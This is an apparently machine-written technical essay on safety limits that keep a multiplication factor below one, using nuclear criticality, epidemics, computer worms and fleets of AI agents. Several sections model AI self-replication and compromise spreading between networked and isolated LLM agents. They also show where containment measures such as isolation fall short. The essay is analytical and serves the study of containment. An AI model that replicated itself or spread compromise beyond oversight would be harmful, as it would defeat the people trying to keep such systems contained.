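# Growth-rate limits in place of quantity limits: safety specifications that keep a multiplication factor below one

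## Two kinds of safety limit: how much is released and how fast it multiplies

A growth bound is a safety limit on how fast something multiplies. The more familiar quantity cap limits how many units, or how much material, may be released or present. Quantity caps suit poisons because a kilogram of poison in a storeroom does not grow, and anyone who knows the lethal dose can calculate the most harm it could do. But if a hazard makes more of itself, capping the starting amount does not limit the later amount. One viable bacterium in warm broth can become millions overnight, and one working copy of a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can spread to every vulnerable machine within its reach.

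US law on dangerous biological material already treats toxins and organisms differently. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, a researcher or physician may hold up to 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin, 500 mg of saxitoxin or 1,000 mg of ricin without coming under the regulations. For organisms, the exclusions in the Code of Federal Regulations depend on viability. A validated procedure must have inactivated the agent or removed all viable cells, spores and virus particles. A small allowance by weight would make little sense for organisms, since a single surviving cell could regrow the culture.

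A nuclear fuel plant cannot follow the safe rule of leaving nothing viable, because stray neutrons are always present in uranium, and some of them will split atoms and release more neutrons. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires only that all nuclear processes in plants that process nuclear fuel be subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions, with an approved margin. This is a legal limit on growth, which allows chain reactions to start provided that they die out.

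### Successors, generations and extinction

A successor is a new unit that an existing unit produces, such as a neutron from a fission that another neutron caused, an infection caught from an earlier case, or a copy that a worm installs. The units a chain starts with form generation zero, their successors form generation one, and so on. The multiplication factor is the average number of successors per unit in a generation. A chain is subcritical when this factor is below one, critical when it equals one, and supercritical when it is above one. A growth bound requires the factor to stay below a stated value less than one, such as 0.9.

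With software, it is not obvious what should count as a successor. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself (model weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision. A limit on such replicas would not cover an agent that gets other running agents to pass on its instructions, because this copies no weights. Limiting that kind of spread would require counting the instructed agents as successors.

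The standard model for such chains is the branching process, in which each unit independently produces a random number of successors. In the simplest version, the Galton–Watson process, that number has the same distribution for every unit, with mean *m*. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) restates the classical result that the population is certain to die out if *m* is at most one and has a positive probability of surviving if *m* is greater than one. When units come in several types that produce one another, a single average is not enough to determine whether the population can survive.

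A subcritical chain, with *m* below one, dies out because its average size shrinks towards zero. A chain that starts from one unit has on average *mⁿ* units in generation *n*. Since the number of units is a whole number, the probability that any are left cannot exceed the average number left. With *m* = 0.9, the chance that the chain is still going after 50 generations is therefore at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. For a chain started by a thousand units, the bound is a thousand times larger. It is above one at generation 50, and so tells us nothing, but falls to about half a per cent some 65 generations later. At *m* = 1 the average stays at one, so the bound never falls. The chain still dies out, provided that the number of successors varies, but this can take a very long time.

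This argument depends only on the mean number of successors per unit. It holds whether most units produce about one successor or a few produce dozens and the rest none, so a verifier would not need to know how successors are distributed among units.

### The neutron factor k and the infection factor R

For neutrons, the multiplication factor is written *k*. The European Nuclear Society's *Multiplication factor* defines it as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The *Criticality accident requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which apply to fuel storage at US power reactors, use a version called k-effective, which is the ratio of neutron production to neutron absorption and leakage. The two definitions agree because every neutron is eventually absorbed or leaks out, so the total lost is the size of one generation and the total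 produced is the size of the next.

For infections, the multiplication factor is the reproductive number, *R*, which is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes. Epidemiologists usually define *R* in terms of a single infected individual, but they can also compute it for each generation of cases, which makes it very similar to *k*. *An investigation of a measles outbreak in Japan and Taiwan, China* did this for an outbreak in the spring of 2018. It sorted cases into generations by known contacts, or by assuming a constant 11 days between generations, and then estimated the average number of secondary cases per case in each generation.

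Neither number belongs to the unit alone. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006) explains, *k* depends on the geometry of the system, on its material composition and on how the neutrons are distributed in it. The document's own example is a vessel of uranium dioxide powder. Dry, it is subcritical; adding water may be enough to make it critical, although nobody has added any uranium. (Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily.)

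Epidemiologists handle the same dependence by keeping two versions of *R*. The basic reproductive number, *R*₀, is the number of secondary infections from a typical case in a completely susceptible population. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, distinguish it from the effective reproductive number, which applies to a population that may be partly immune. The effective number is usually lower than *R*₀ because, according to *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data*, people acquire immunity or change their behaviour. *Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* defines the effective number as the number of people an individual would be expected to infect "if conditions remain unchanged".

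An *R* of 0.8 during a lockdown depends on both the virus and the lockdown, and it can stop holding the day people go back to work. A growth limit meant to last therefore has to specify the conditions it covers, as the fuel storage rule does. Unless the plant can rule out flooding, its operator must calculate k-effective for fresh fuel assuming the racks hold the most reactive fuel allowed and are full of unborated water, and the result must not exceed 0.95.

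Mathematically, *k* and *R* are more or less the same quantity. The nuclear practice is hard to carry over to other replicators because people have less control over the conditions in which those replicators multiply. Engineers build the medium in which neutrons multiply. Barto (2015), writing on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blog, describes how plants keep spent fuel subcritical by spacing the assemblies and adding boron, which captures neutrons before they reach uranium atoms. In a working reactor, operators adjust *k* on purpose. Public health officials can vaccinate and isolate people, but they mostly have to work with the population as it is and cannot redesign who meets whom. Computer networks fall somewhere between, since people engineered every part of them but no single engineer decides what gets connected.

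Neutrons also do not change from one generation to the next, so a multiplication factor measured for one generation holds for the next in the same medium. Pathogens change as they spread, and *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* studies how selection acted on the variants of SARS-CoV-2. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that reproduce. Inherited changes can produce a variant whose reproductive number exceeds one, so a bound verified for the original system does not automatically cover its descendants.

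### Growth per generation and growth per day

The multiplication factor measures growth per generation, however long a generation lasts. An *R* of 2 means that cases double with each generation of infections, but *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) points out that it doesn't show how fast that doubling happens. That also depends on the generation interval, the time between a person becoming infected and infecting somebody else. Wallinga and Lipsitch give a mean of 2.85 days for influenza A, from a Japanese household study, and on the order of 20 years for hepatitis C. For neutrons, it is a small fraction of a second.

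The difference is just as large when cases are declining. At a factor of 0.9, the number of new cases halves in six to seven generations. If every interval equals the mean, that takes 19 days for influenza and about 130 years for hepatitis C, though both satisfy the same growth bound. The expected total number of cases in a chain depends on the factor, not the interval, but a regulator who wants the outbreak over by next year also needs to know the interval.

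Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call *R* the strength of an epidemic and the exponential growth rate per unit of time, written *r*, its speed. The two are linked by an equation that demographers have long used for human populations. In the form that Wallinga and Lipsitch give it, with *g*(*a*) for the share of generation intervals that have length *a*:

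1/*R* = ∫ e^(−*ra*) *g*(*a*) d*a*

*R* crosses one exactly when *r* crosses zero, whatever the generation intervals are. If *r* is zero, the exponential equals one everywhere, and because the shares *g*(*a*) add up to one, the integral and *R* are also one. If *r* is positive, the exponential is below one for every interval longer than zero, so the integral is below one and *R* is above one. If *r* is negative, these inequalities reverse.

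Away from the threshold, the shape of the distribution of generation intervals affects *R*. If all intervals equal the mean *T*, the equation reduces to *R* = e^(*rT*). In the simplest epidemic model, where infected people recover at a constant rate, it becomes *R* = 1 + *rT*. For hepatitis C, which grew by 0.096 a year, the linear formula gives an *R* of 2.9 and the exponential one gives 6.8. For the 1918 influenza, which grew by about 0.20 a day, they give 1.57 and 1.77, and Wallinga and Lipsitch got 1.73 using the observed intervals. The two formulas converge as *rT* approaches zero.

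Steadily falling numbers are enough to show that the multiplication factor is below one. Calculating how far below also requires the generation intervals, but the mean interval alone gives an upper limit. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that *R* is at most e^(*rT*) for any distribution of intervals with mean *T*, and this limit also holds when numbers are declining. For example, if influenza cases halve every week and the mean interval is 2.85 days, *R* is at most about 0.75. This assumes that the decline comes from cases failing to replace themselves under stable conditions, and that the counts are reliable.

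Strength and speed also correspond to two ways of reducing a multiplication factor. Dushoff and Park consider an Ebola-like infection with an *R* of 1.5 and a mean generation interval of 16.2 days. One way to halt its growth is to cut everybody's transmission by a factor of 1.5, for instance by vaccinating a third of the population with a perfect vaccine. Another is to isolate infected people at a constant rate of about 2.7 per cent a day, so that enough of them are removed before they infect anyone. Either measure brings the infection exactly to the threshold, and anything stronger makes it subcritical. Designers of growth bounds for other kinds of replicator can likewise limit how many successors a unit can produce or remove units before they produce them.

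### A growth bound as a safety specification

A growth bound could serve as the safety specification in a framework proposed for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, produced by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is only as good as the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and to err on the side of assuming too much.

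Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification. This is part of their reply to the objection that nobody can model the world in enough detail. It also makes coarse specifications attractive. A limit on mass or energy requires very little modelling, whereas "never cause harm" requires a theory of harm and a model of nearly everything. If a device can release only a limited amount of energy, the damage it can do by heat or blast is also limited, and the verifier does not have to know what the device is for or who is standing next to it. They call specifications of this general sort "conservative", which means that satisfying them is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so they will also forbid some harmless things.

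Mass and energy limits fail for replicators because a replicator draws the material and energy for its successors from its surroundings, so its own mass and contents hardly matter. A virus builds its copies from the host's cells, a computer worm runs on the electricity of the machines it infects, and a neutron releases energy already stored in the uranium.

A multiplication factor might fill this gap. It is a single number, and it requires knowing only how many successors each unit leaves, not what each unit does to its surroundings. A system can also satisfy a limit on the factor completely, which Dalrymple and colleagues ask of any specification. If the factor has to stay below 0.9, the system gains nothing further under the specification by driving it towards zero. But the factor is a proxy for harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which track harm well in ordinary circumstances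 can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against them. A subcritical chain can still do damage before it ends, and a single unit may be harmful enough on its own. The factor is also an average over circumstances that an opponent, or the replicator itself, may be able to choose.

Can a multiplication factor verified to be below one still serve as a safety specification where limits on mass and energy fail? Regulators already rely on something close to this for stored nuclear fuel, where they control the medium and the particles never change. For pathogens, worms and AI agents, someone would have to establish that factor in surroundings that nobody designed for the purpose.

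## How much total harm a factor below one allows

A factor below one guarantees that a chain will end, but the chain may do a lot of damage first. If each unit does about the same amount of harm, the total harm is proportional to the number of units that ever exist, so a safety specification has to limit that number too.

Suppose a chain starts from *N* units and has a factor of *R*. Adding up the average sizes of its generations gives the expected total *T*:

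*T* = *N* + *NR* + *NR*² + *NR*³ + …

Multiplying by *R* turns each term into the next one, so *RT* is the same sum without its first term, which is *T* − *N*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = *N*/(1 − *R*)

This works only if *R* is below one, since otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite. The formula stays the same even if some units produce far more successors than others. If *R* is only an upper limit on the factor, the formula gives an upper limit on the expected total.

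The table applies this to a chain that starts from one unit. The last two columns assume that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, which arises when a unit has many independent chances to reproduce and each is unlikely to succeed.

| *R* | Expected total | Median total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 87 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 995 |

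Most of the increase in the expected total happens when the factor is close to one. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight units to the total, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds eighty. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* makes the same comparison for two pathogens that cannot cause a lasting epidemic. One with a factor of 0.1 causes outbreaks of about 1.1 cases on average, and one with a factor of 0.9 causes outbreaks of ten.

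When the factor is exactly one, the expected total harm is infinite, even though the chain still dies out. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky derive the distribution of outbreak sizes for a simple epidemic at this threshold in an unlimited population (*Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, 2012). Most outbreaks are small, but the probability of an outbreak of exactly *n* cases falls only as *n*^(−3/2), so about one in 180 exceeds 10,000 cases. A guarantee of eventual extinction therefore does little to limit total harm unless the growth bound also keeps the factor some way below one.

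### The spread around the average

The variance of the total follows from a similar argument. Let *V* be the variance of the total for a chain that starts from one unit, and let σ² be the variance of the number of successors per unit. Each successor of the first unit starts a chain of its own, with the same variance *V*. On average there are *R* such chains, which contribute *RV*. The number of successors also varies, and since each one brings an average of 1/(1 − *R*) units with it, this contributes σ²/(1 − *R*)². So *V* = *RV* + σ²/(1 − *R*)², and solving for *V* gives σ²/(1 − *R*)³. For *N* independent starting units the variances add up:

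variance of the total = *N*σ²/(1 − *R*)³

If the number of successors per unit follows a Poisson distribution, its variance σ² equals *R*. With one starting unit and *R* = 0.95, the variance of the total is 0.95/0.05³ = 7,600 and the standard deviation is about 87, more than four times the mean of 20.

In the Poisson case, the total follows the Borel distribution. The same distribution appears in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026), a paper on crowds whose members join in once enough others have. At *R* = 0.95, more than half of all chains end with one or two units. About 4 per cent pass 100 units, and those chains contain over 60 per cent of all units.

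*Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated city where residents move if too few of their neighbours are of their own type. One departure can make other residents want to leave. Each trial relocated one satisfied resident, and there were 2,000 trials at each level of tolerance. At the more tolerant settings, the average cascade size was within about 15 per cent of 1/(1 − *R*), but the median cascade was a single move, so someone who watched only a handful would probably have concluded that cascades stay small. At less tolerant settings, the formula predicted cascades about twice as large as those observed, probably because the cascades overlapped.

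Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, calculated the distribution of total infections for Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. Code Red found its victims by trying internet addresses at random. If a limit stopped each infected machine after 10,000 addresses, it would infect about 0.83 others on average. Starting from ten infected machines, the expected total is about 59 and the standard deviation about 41. (The paper prints 45 because its variance formula omits a factor of *R*.) The total stays below 150 with 95 per cent probability and below 360 with 99 per cent probability. A thousand simulated outbreaks closely matched the predicted distribution. In one of them, the worm reached about 300 machines, though fewer than 30 were active at once.

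In practice, the number of successors often varies more than the Poisson distribution allows. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, studied monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, when the virus regularly passed from animals to people but its chains among people died out. They estimated an *R* of 0.30 and found that a minority of patients caused most of the infections. When they included this inequality, their model produced more single cases and more large chains, but fewer chains of intermediate size. The same degree of inequality at *R* = 0.95 would leave the mean total at 20 but raise the standard deviation from 87 to about 168.

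All of Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's models predicted more long chains of infection than doctors had recorded. The researchers suggest that chains may have ended because there were no more susceptible people nearby, though the data were not enough to tell. If so, the formula overestimated the spread, which is the safer error.

### What a quantity cap does when the factor exceeds one

Above one, some chains die out by luck and the rest escape, meaning that they keep growing until something else stops them. Let *q* be the probability that one unit's line of descent dies out. This happens only if the lines of all its successors die out, which for a unit with *j* successors has probability *qʲ*. Averaging over the possible values of *j*, with *pⱼ* for the probability of having *j* successors, gives

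*q* = Σ *pⱼqʲ*

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton–Watson process* (Okada and Nishiura, 2026) shows that the true probability is the smallest non-negative solution, which is below one whenever the factor exceeds one.

With Poisson successors the equation becomes *q* = e^(−*R*(1 − *q*)). At *R* = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42, so a single unit escapes 58 per cent of the time. The lines of *N* independent units all die out with probability *q^N*, so the chance of escape is 1 − *q^N*, or about 99 per cent for five units.

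A quantity cap can lower the chance of escape, but it doesn't limit the damage afterwards. At *R* = 1.5, even a cap of one unit fails more often than not. At *R* = 1.1, a single unit escapes about 18 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten escapes about 86 per cent of the time. That chance is the same whether the ten arrive together or one each year, provided that conditions don't change. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* likewise treats each imported case as a new chance for a sustained outbreak.

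Unequal spreading makes escape less likely, because more lines end at the first unit. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky use an epidemic model in which people recover at a constant rate. The number of successors in that model varies more than in the Poisson case, and *q* equals 1/*R*. At *R* = 1.5, a single unit escapes only a third of the time, and five units about 87 per cent of the time.

A harmless first release is also weak evidence that the factor is below one. In the Poisson case with a factor of 1.5, 42 per cent of single releases die out, and those that do average fewer than three units in total.

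### Letting the resources run out

A factor above one is tolerable where growth soon exhausts its resources, provided those resources are expendable. This holds for bacteria in a sealed flask, which can consume only the broth. In an epidemic or a worm outbreak, however, the resource is the people or machines that the safety limit was supposed to protect.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary theoretical paper from the Federal Reserve, work out how far a compromise would spread through a large fleet of AI agents that are linked at random. Above the threshold, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, where

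*S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*)

This is the Poisson equation for *q* again, with *S* in place of 1 − *q*. At *R* = 1.5, then, one compromised agent has a 58 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak, and a large outbreak reaches 58 per cent of the fleet. Such an outbreak would stay below 1,000 agents only if the fleet had no more than about 1,700.

The total keeps growing after depletion brings the factor down to one. With an initial factor of 1.5, the factor reaches one when a third of the population has caught the infection, but people who are still infectious go on to infect others, and the final share is 58 per cent. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that in the standard epidemic model this overshoot can reach 29.84 per cent of the population.

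The objection is stronger very close to the threshold. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky found that at a factor of exactly one, the average outbreak grows as the cube root of the population and the largest outbreaks grow as its two-thirds power. In a population of a million, these are on the order of 100 and 10,000 people. Their simulations, in populations of up to a billion, confirmed the cube-root rule for the average. The rule holds approximately as long as the factor differs from one by no more than about 1 divided by the cube root of the population. For a school of a hundred children, this range is roughly 0.8 to 1.2, so a factor of 1.1 need not be a disaster there. For a million people, it is only about 0.99 to 1.01.

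Nagaraj and Lee show that if a fleet is divided into *m* equal blocks with no links between them, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach at most a share *S*/*m* of the whole. With ten blocks and a factor of 1.5, that is about 6 per cent. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in every block can still reach the full 58 per cent. Relying on depletion therefore requires a small, closed population whose loss is acceptable, and a limit on how many such populations the replicator can enter.

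### Combining the two limits

For a factor below one, a single condition can cover both the number of starting units and their growth. If *B* is the largest expected total that a regulator will accept, the condition is

*N*/(1 − *R*) ≤ *B*, or equivalently *R* ≤ 1 − *N*/*B*

With ten starting units and a *B* of 1,000, *R* may be as high as 0.99, before any margin for error in *R*. With a hundred starting units the limit is 0.9, and with a thousand no unit may leave any successors. A designer can therefore allow a higher *R* by starting with fewer units, as long as *R* stays below one.

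This condition limits only the average. With ten starting units, Poisson successors and *R* = 0.99, the standard deviation of the total is about 3,100, and the total exceeds 1,000 a little less than one time in five. A regulator may prefer to require a 99 per cent chance of staying below 1,000. The permitted factor then depends on how much the verifier knows about the successors:

| What the verifier knows | Highest permitted *R* |
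|---|---|
| Only the mean | 0 |
| The mean, and that the variance is no larger than in the Poisson case | just under 0.90 |
| That successors follow a Poisson distribution | just under 0.94 |

The first row uses Markov's inequality, which says that the probability of the total reaching *B* is at most the expected total divided by *B*. With ten starting units, this bound already reaches 1 per cent. The second row uses Cantelli's inequality, which also takes the variance into account. A verifier can therefore prove that a chain will end without knowing how unequally units reproduce, but needs some information about that to prove that the chain will probably stay small.

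### Steady leakage

The number of starting units is not always settled at the outset. Animals keep infecting people with monkeypox, and stray neutrons keep appearing in stored uranium. If *s* new units enter in every generation, the average size of the next generation is *R* times the size of the current one, plus *s*. The size *x* settles where *x* = *Rx* + *s*, which gives

*x* = *s*/(1 − *R*)

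With five units introduced per generation and *R* = 0.9, the population settles at 50 units per generation. The growth bound keeps this level from rising, but the running total still increases without limit. Each introduced unit leads to ten units on average, including itself, so a budget of 1,000 covers 100 introductions, or 20 generations at five per generation.

Leakage can also raise the number of cases while the factor stays the same. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith cite reports that human monkeypox had become 20 times as common since the eradication of smallpox in the late 1970s. If animals had kept infecting people at a constant rate, the formula implies that *R* would have had to rise from 0.30 to about 0.965. Twenty times as many infections from animals would have produced the same increase with *R* still at 0.30, well within a growth bound of 0.9.

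A growth bound therefore still needs a cap on introductions. If the harm accumulates, the cap has to limit the total number of units ever introduced. If only the number present at one time matters, a cap on introductions per generation is enough.

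## When there are several types: which number has to be below one

The formulas for total harm assumed that all units have the same multiplication factor, but often they do not. A neutron near the wall of a vessel is more likely to leak out than one in the middle, and a nurse has more chances to pass on an infection than someone who works alone. A verifier could check that the average factor over the whole population is below one, or that the replicator cannot sustain itself within any one group, but a replicator can pass both checks and still spread.

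### The next-generation matrix

The next-generation matrix lists the average number of successors of each type that one unit of each type produces. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) used it to define the basic reproductive number for mixed populations. *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough) shows how to calculate each entry for diseases with several stages or settings. Each entry is the sum, over all states, of the average time an infected individual spends in a state multiplied by the rate at which individuals in that state cause infections of the given type.

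*Theory of infectious disease spillover at an ecological boundary* does this for hosts that move between two habitats, A and B. With some invented numbers, suppose that hosts stay infectious for ten days on average and move to the other habitat at a rate of 10 per cent a day. A host infected in A then spends on average 6.7 of its infectious days in A and 3.3 in B. If an infectious host causes 0.12 infections a day in A and 0.03 a day in B, the matrix is:

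| Host infected in | New infections in A | New infections in B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Filling in the matrix requires deciding what counts as a new infection. Van den Driessche and Watmough illustrate this with a tuberculosis model in which treatment sometimes fails and the patient returns to the latent stage. Suppose a patient causes an average of 0.4 infections per pass through the disease and has a 20 per cent chance of returning for another pass. Counting only people who were not infected before gives a factor of 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Counting each failed treatment as a new infection gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the step from latent to infectious also counts, each pass takes two generations and the factor is √0.6, or about 0.77. All three factors cross one under the same conditions, but only the last would violate a growth bound of 0.7, so a growth bound has to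 come with a rule for what counts as a new infection.

### Growth when types feed one another

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a matrix for two classes of AI agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. The other class is more isolated but still reads some of what the networked agents produce. Each entry is the number of agents that one compromised agent durably compromises before somebody removes it. The values are illustrative and do not come from measurements:

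| Compromised agent | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each class the factor is below one, so neither class could sustain the spread alone. To see what happens when they are connected, we can multiply the matrix out over several generations:

| Generation | Size, started by one networked agent | Growth | Size, started by one isolated agent | Growth |
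|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.150 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.098 | 1.08 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.093 | 1.18 | 1.091 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.092 | 1.29 | 1.092 |

Both chains settle at the same growth per generation, 1.092, whichever class they start in. This is the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a factor by which some mix of types grows without changing its proportions. Diekmann and colleagues define the basic reproductive number as the spectral radius because it determines long-run growth. The average size of every chain eventually shrinks to zero if this number is below one, but if it is above one, a chain can grow without limit if it starts with a type that can lead to the growing mix.

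The spectral radius is also an average, weighted by each type's share once the mix has settled. In Matsuoka's example, the mix settles at about 62 per cent networked agents and 38 per cent isolated ones. A networked agent produces 1.15 successors in total and an isolated one 1.00, so the weighted average is 1.092. *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* similarly explains the "typical" infected individual in the usual definition of *R*₀ as a blend of all groups in their proportions during early exponential growth. These proportions can be very different from the groups' shares of the population.

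The spectral radius always lies between the smallest and largest totals, so the system is subcritical if every type produces fewer than one successor in total. When some totals are above one and others below, the verifier needs the individual matrix entries, which can be hard to get. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* reconstructed a matrix for low- and high-risk groups from the two groups' totals, the overall reproductive number and an assumption about the high-risk group's relative amount of contact.

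### A test for two types

For two types, Matsuoka gives a test that doesn't require calculating the spectral radius. Let *a* and *d* be the factors within each type, *b* the number of type-two successors of a type-one unit, and *c* the number of type-one successors of a type-two unit. If a mix of *x* units of type one and *y* of type two grows by a factor of λ, then

*ax* + *cy* = λ*x* and *bx* + *dy* = λ*y*

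Moving the *a* and *d* terms to the right and multiplying the two equations together gives

*bc* = (λ − *a*)(λ − *d*)

The spectral radius is the larger solution for λ, and it is at least as large as both *a* and *d*. From that point upwards, the right-hand side rises steadily from zero. If *a* and *d* are below one, the solution is therefore above one exactly when the right-hand side is still too small at λ = 1, which means that

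*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Counting a round trip between the two classes gives the same condition. A networked agent starts a chain within its own class that averages 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, and these compromise 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents. Each of those starts a chain of about 1.8 isolated agents, which together compromise 1.8 × 0.55, or about one, networked agent. Each networked agent therefore leads to about 1.6 new ones through the isolated class, and because this is more than one, the number of compromised agents grows.

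In Matsuoka's second case, four measures (message isolation, quarantined imports, configurations that agents cannot change, and faster removal) lower the factors within the classes to 0.35 and 0.12 and the cross terms to 0.08 and 0.10. The spectral radius falls to 0.381. Much less would have been enough to make the system subcritical. With the original values, blocking all traffic from networked to isolated agents brings the spectral radius down to 0.75, even if the other direction stays open. Further isolation between the classes cannot bring it lower, because networked agents still compromise one another.

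Isolation can also raise the factor above one if it changes how units spend their time. In the habitat example the spectral radius is 0.86. If a fence closes the border, a host infected in A spends all ten days there and causes 1.2 infections, so the disease can sustain itself in A. Without the fence, the factor stayed below one because hosts moved to a place where they infected fewer others. Someone who plans to separate two groups should therefore recalculate the factors within them and not just set the cross terms to zero.

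Malaria is the extreme case, in which all growth comes from the cross terms. People infect only mosquitoes and mosquitoes infect only people, so *a* and *d* are zero and the condition for growth is *bc* > 1. In the early twentieth century, many people thought malaria would persist as long as there were mosquitoes. Brauer (2017) recounts in *Mathematical epidemiology* that Ronald Ross used a simple model to show that malaria would die out if the mosquito population were reduced below a critical level, and that field trials supported him.

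If each infected person infects four mosquitoes and each infected mosquito infects 0.2 people, *bc* is 0.8 and the disease dies out. Someone who averaged the two factors would get 2.1 and wrongly expect rapid growth. The spectral radius is √0.8, or about 0.89, because infection takes two generations to pass from a person to mosquitoes and back to people. Many researchers count that whole cycle as one generation instead and would report 0.8.

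### The importance of each type

All chains in Matsuoka's first example end up growing at the same rate, but a chain started by an isolated agent settles at about 86 per cent of the size of one started by a networked agent. If a networked agent has a weight of 1, an isolated agent should therefore have a weight of 0.86.

Reactor physicists call this kind of weight the importance of a neutron. A neutron deep inside the uranium has a higher importance than one at the edge, which will probably leak out before it splits an atom. Importance depends on where a unit's descendants end up as well as on how many immediate successors it has, so a unit with few successors can still be important if they land where conditions for growth are good.

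Weighting successors by importance gives every type the same multiplication factor. A networked agent has weight 1, and its successors have a combined weight of 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.86, or about 1.09 times its own. An isolated agent has weight 0.86, and its successors have a combined weight of 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.86, or about 0.94, which is again about 1.09 times its own. This shared factor makes the weights useful for proving a growth bound.

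For a subcritical system, a regulator will also want to know how much total harm each type can lead to. The formula 1/(1 − *R*) no longer gives the right answer if the spectral radius simply replaces *R*. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a general formula that gives the expected size of a cascade for each type of starting agent. It follows from the fact that a unit's total is one, for the unit itself, plus the totals of all its successors. With the malaria numbers, where *P* is the total for a chain that starts with a person and *M* the total for one that starts with a mosquito:

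*P* = 1 + 4*M* and *M* = 1 + 0.2*P*

The solution is *P* = 25 and *M* = 6, whereas 1/(1 − 0.89) would give about 9.5 for both. A chain started by one person grows fourfold in its first generation, although the system is subcritical. So a bound on the spectral radius guarantees that chains end, but a limit on total harm has to weight each type of introduction separately. The difference is small for Matsuoka's agents after isolation, with an expected total of 1.70 for a networked agent and 1.33 for an isolated one.

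Some compromised agents are not successors of other agents. Matsuoka points out that a common release or a broadcast that reaches many agents at once is an outside event, which the matrix does not include. A malicious update sent to 10,000 agents would count as 10,000 introductions, even if the spectral radius were 0.381.

### Pockets and unequal contacts

However many types there are, the spectral radius is at least as large as the factor within any single group. If a group's factor is *a*, one member leaves on average *aⁿ* descendants in generation *n* through that group alone, and other groups can only add to this. Suppose a worm has a factor of 0.5 among 99,000 of a company's 100,000 machines and 1.5 among the other 1,000, which run outdated software. The average over all machines is 0.51, but the spectral radius is at least 1.5. A single copy that reaches an outdated machine has a good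 chance of starting a large outbreak among the outdated machines.

The spectral radius arguably exaggerates the danger of so small a pocket. The calculation for depleted populations suggests that a large outbreak would reach about 580 of the outdated machines and then run out of targets. Copies that leave the pocket would start chains of about two machines each. Whether this is tolerable depends on the size of the pocket and on how many copies leave it. A regulator who wants to exempt small pockets needs to know both, and neither can be worked out from the average of 0.51.

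Even without separate groups, differences in contact rates raise the factor. Suppose 90 per cent of people have one contact a day and 10 per cent have eleven, for a mean of two. If each person causes 0.25 infections per daily contact over the course of the illness, the average person causes 0.5. But people with eleven contacts are also eleven times as likely to catch the infection, so they make up 55 per cent of new cases. The average new case causes 0.55 × 2.75 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 1.6 infections, so the disease spreads.

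The general correction follows from a formula in Diekmann and colleagues' paper, which replaces the mean contact rate with the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. In terms of the multiplication factor this becomes

*R* = average factor × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of contact rates divided by their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the correction doubles the factor, so the simple average would have to be below 0.5.

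This is consistent with the earlier result that whether a chain dies out depends only on the mean number of successors, however unequally they are spread, because that result assumed that every new unit has the same chance of being prolific. The correction is needed when the units that produce the most successors are also the ones the replicator reaches most often. If a few people are unusually infectious but no more likely than others to catch the disease, the simple average is correct.

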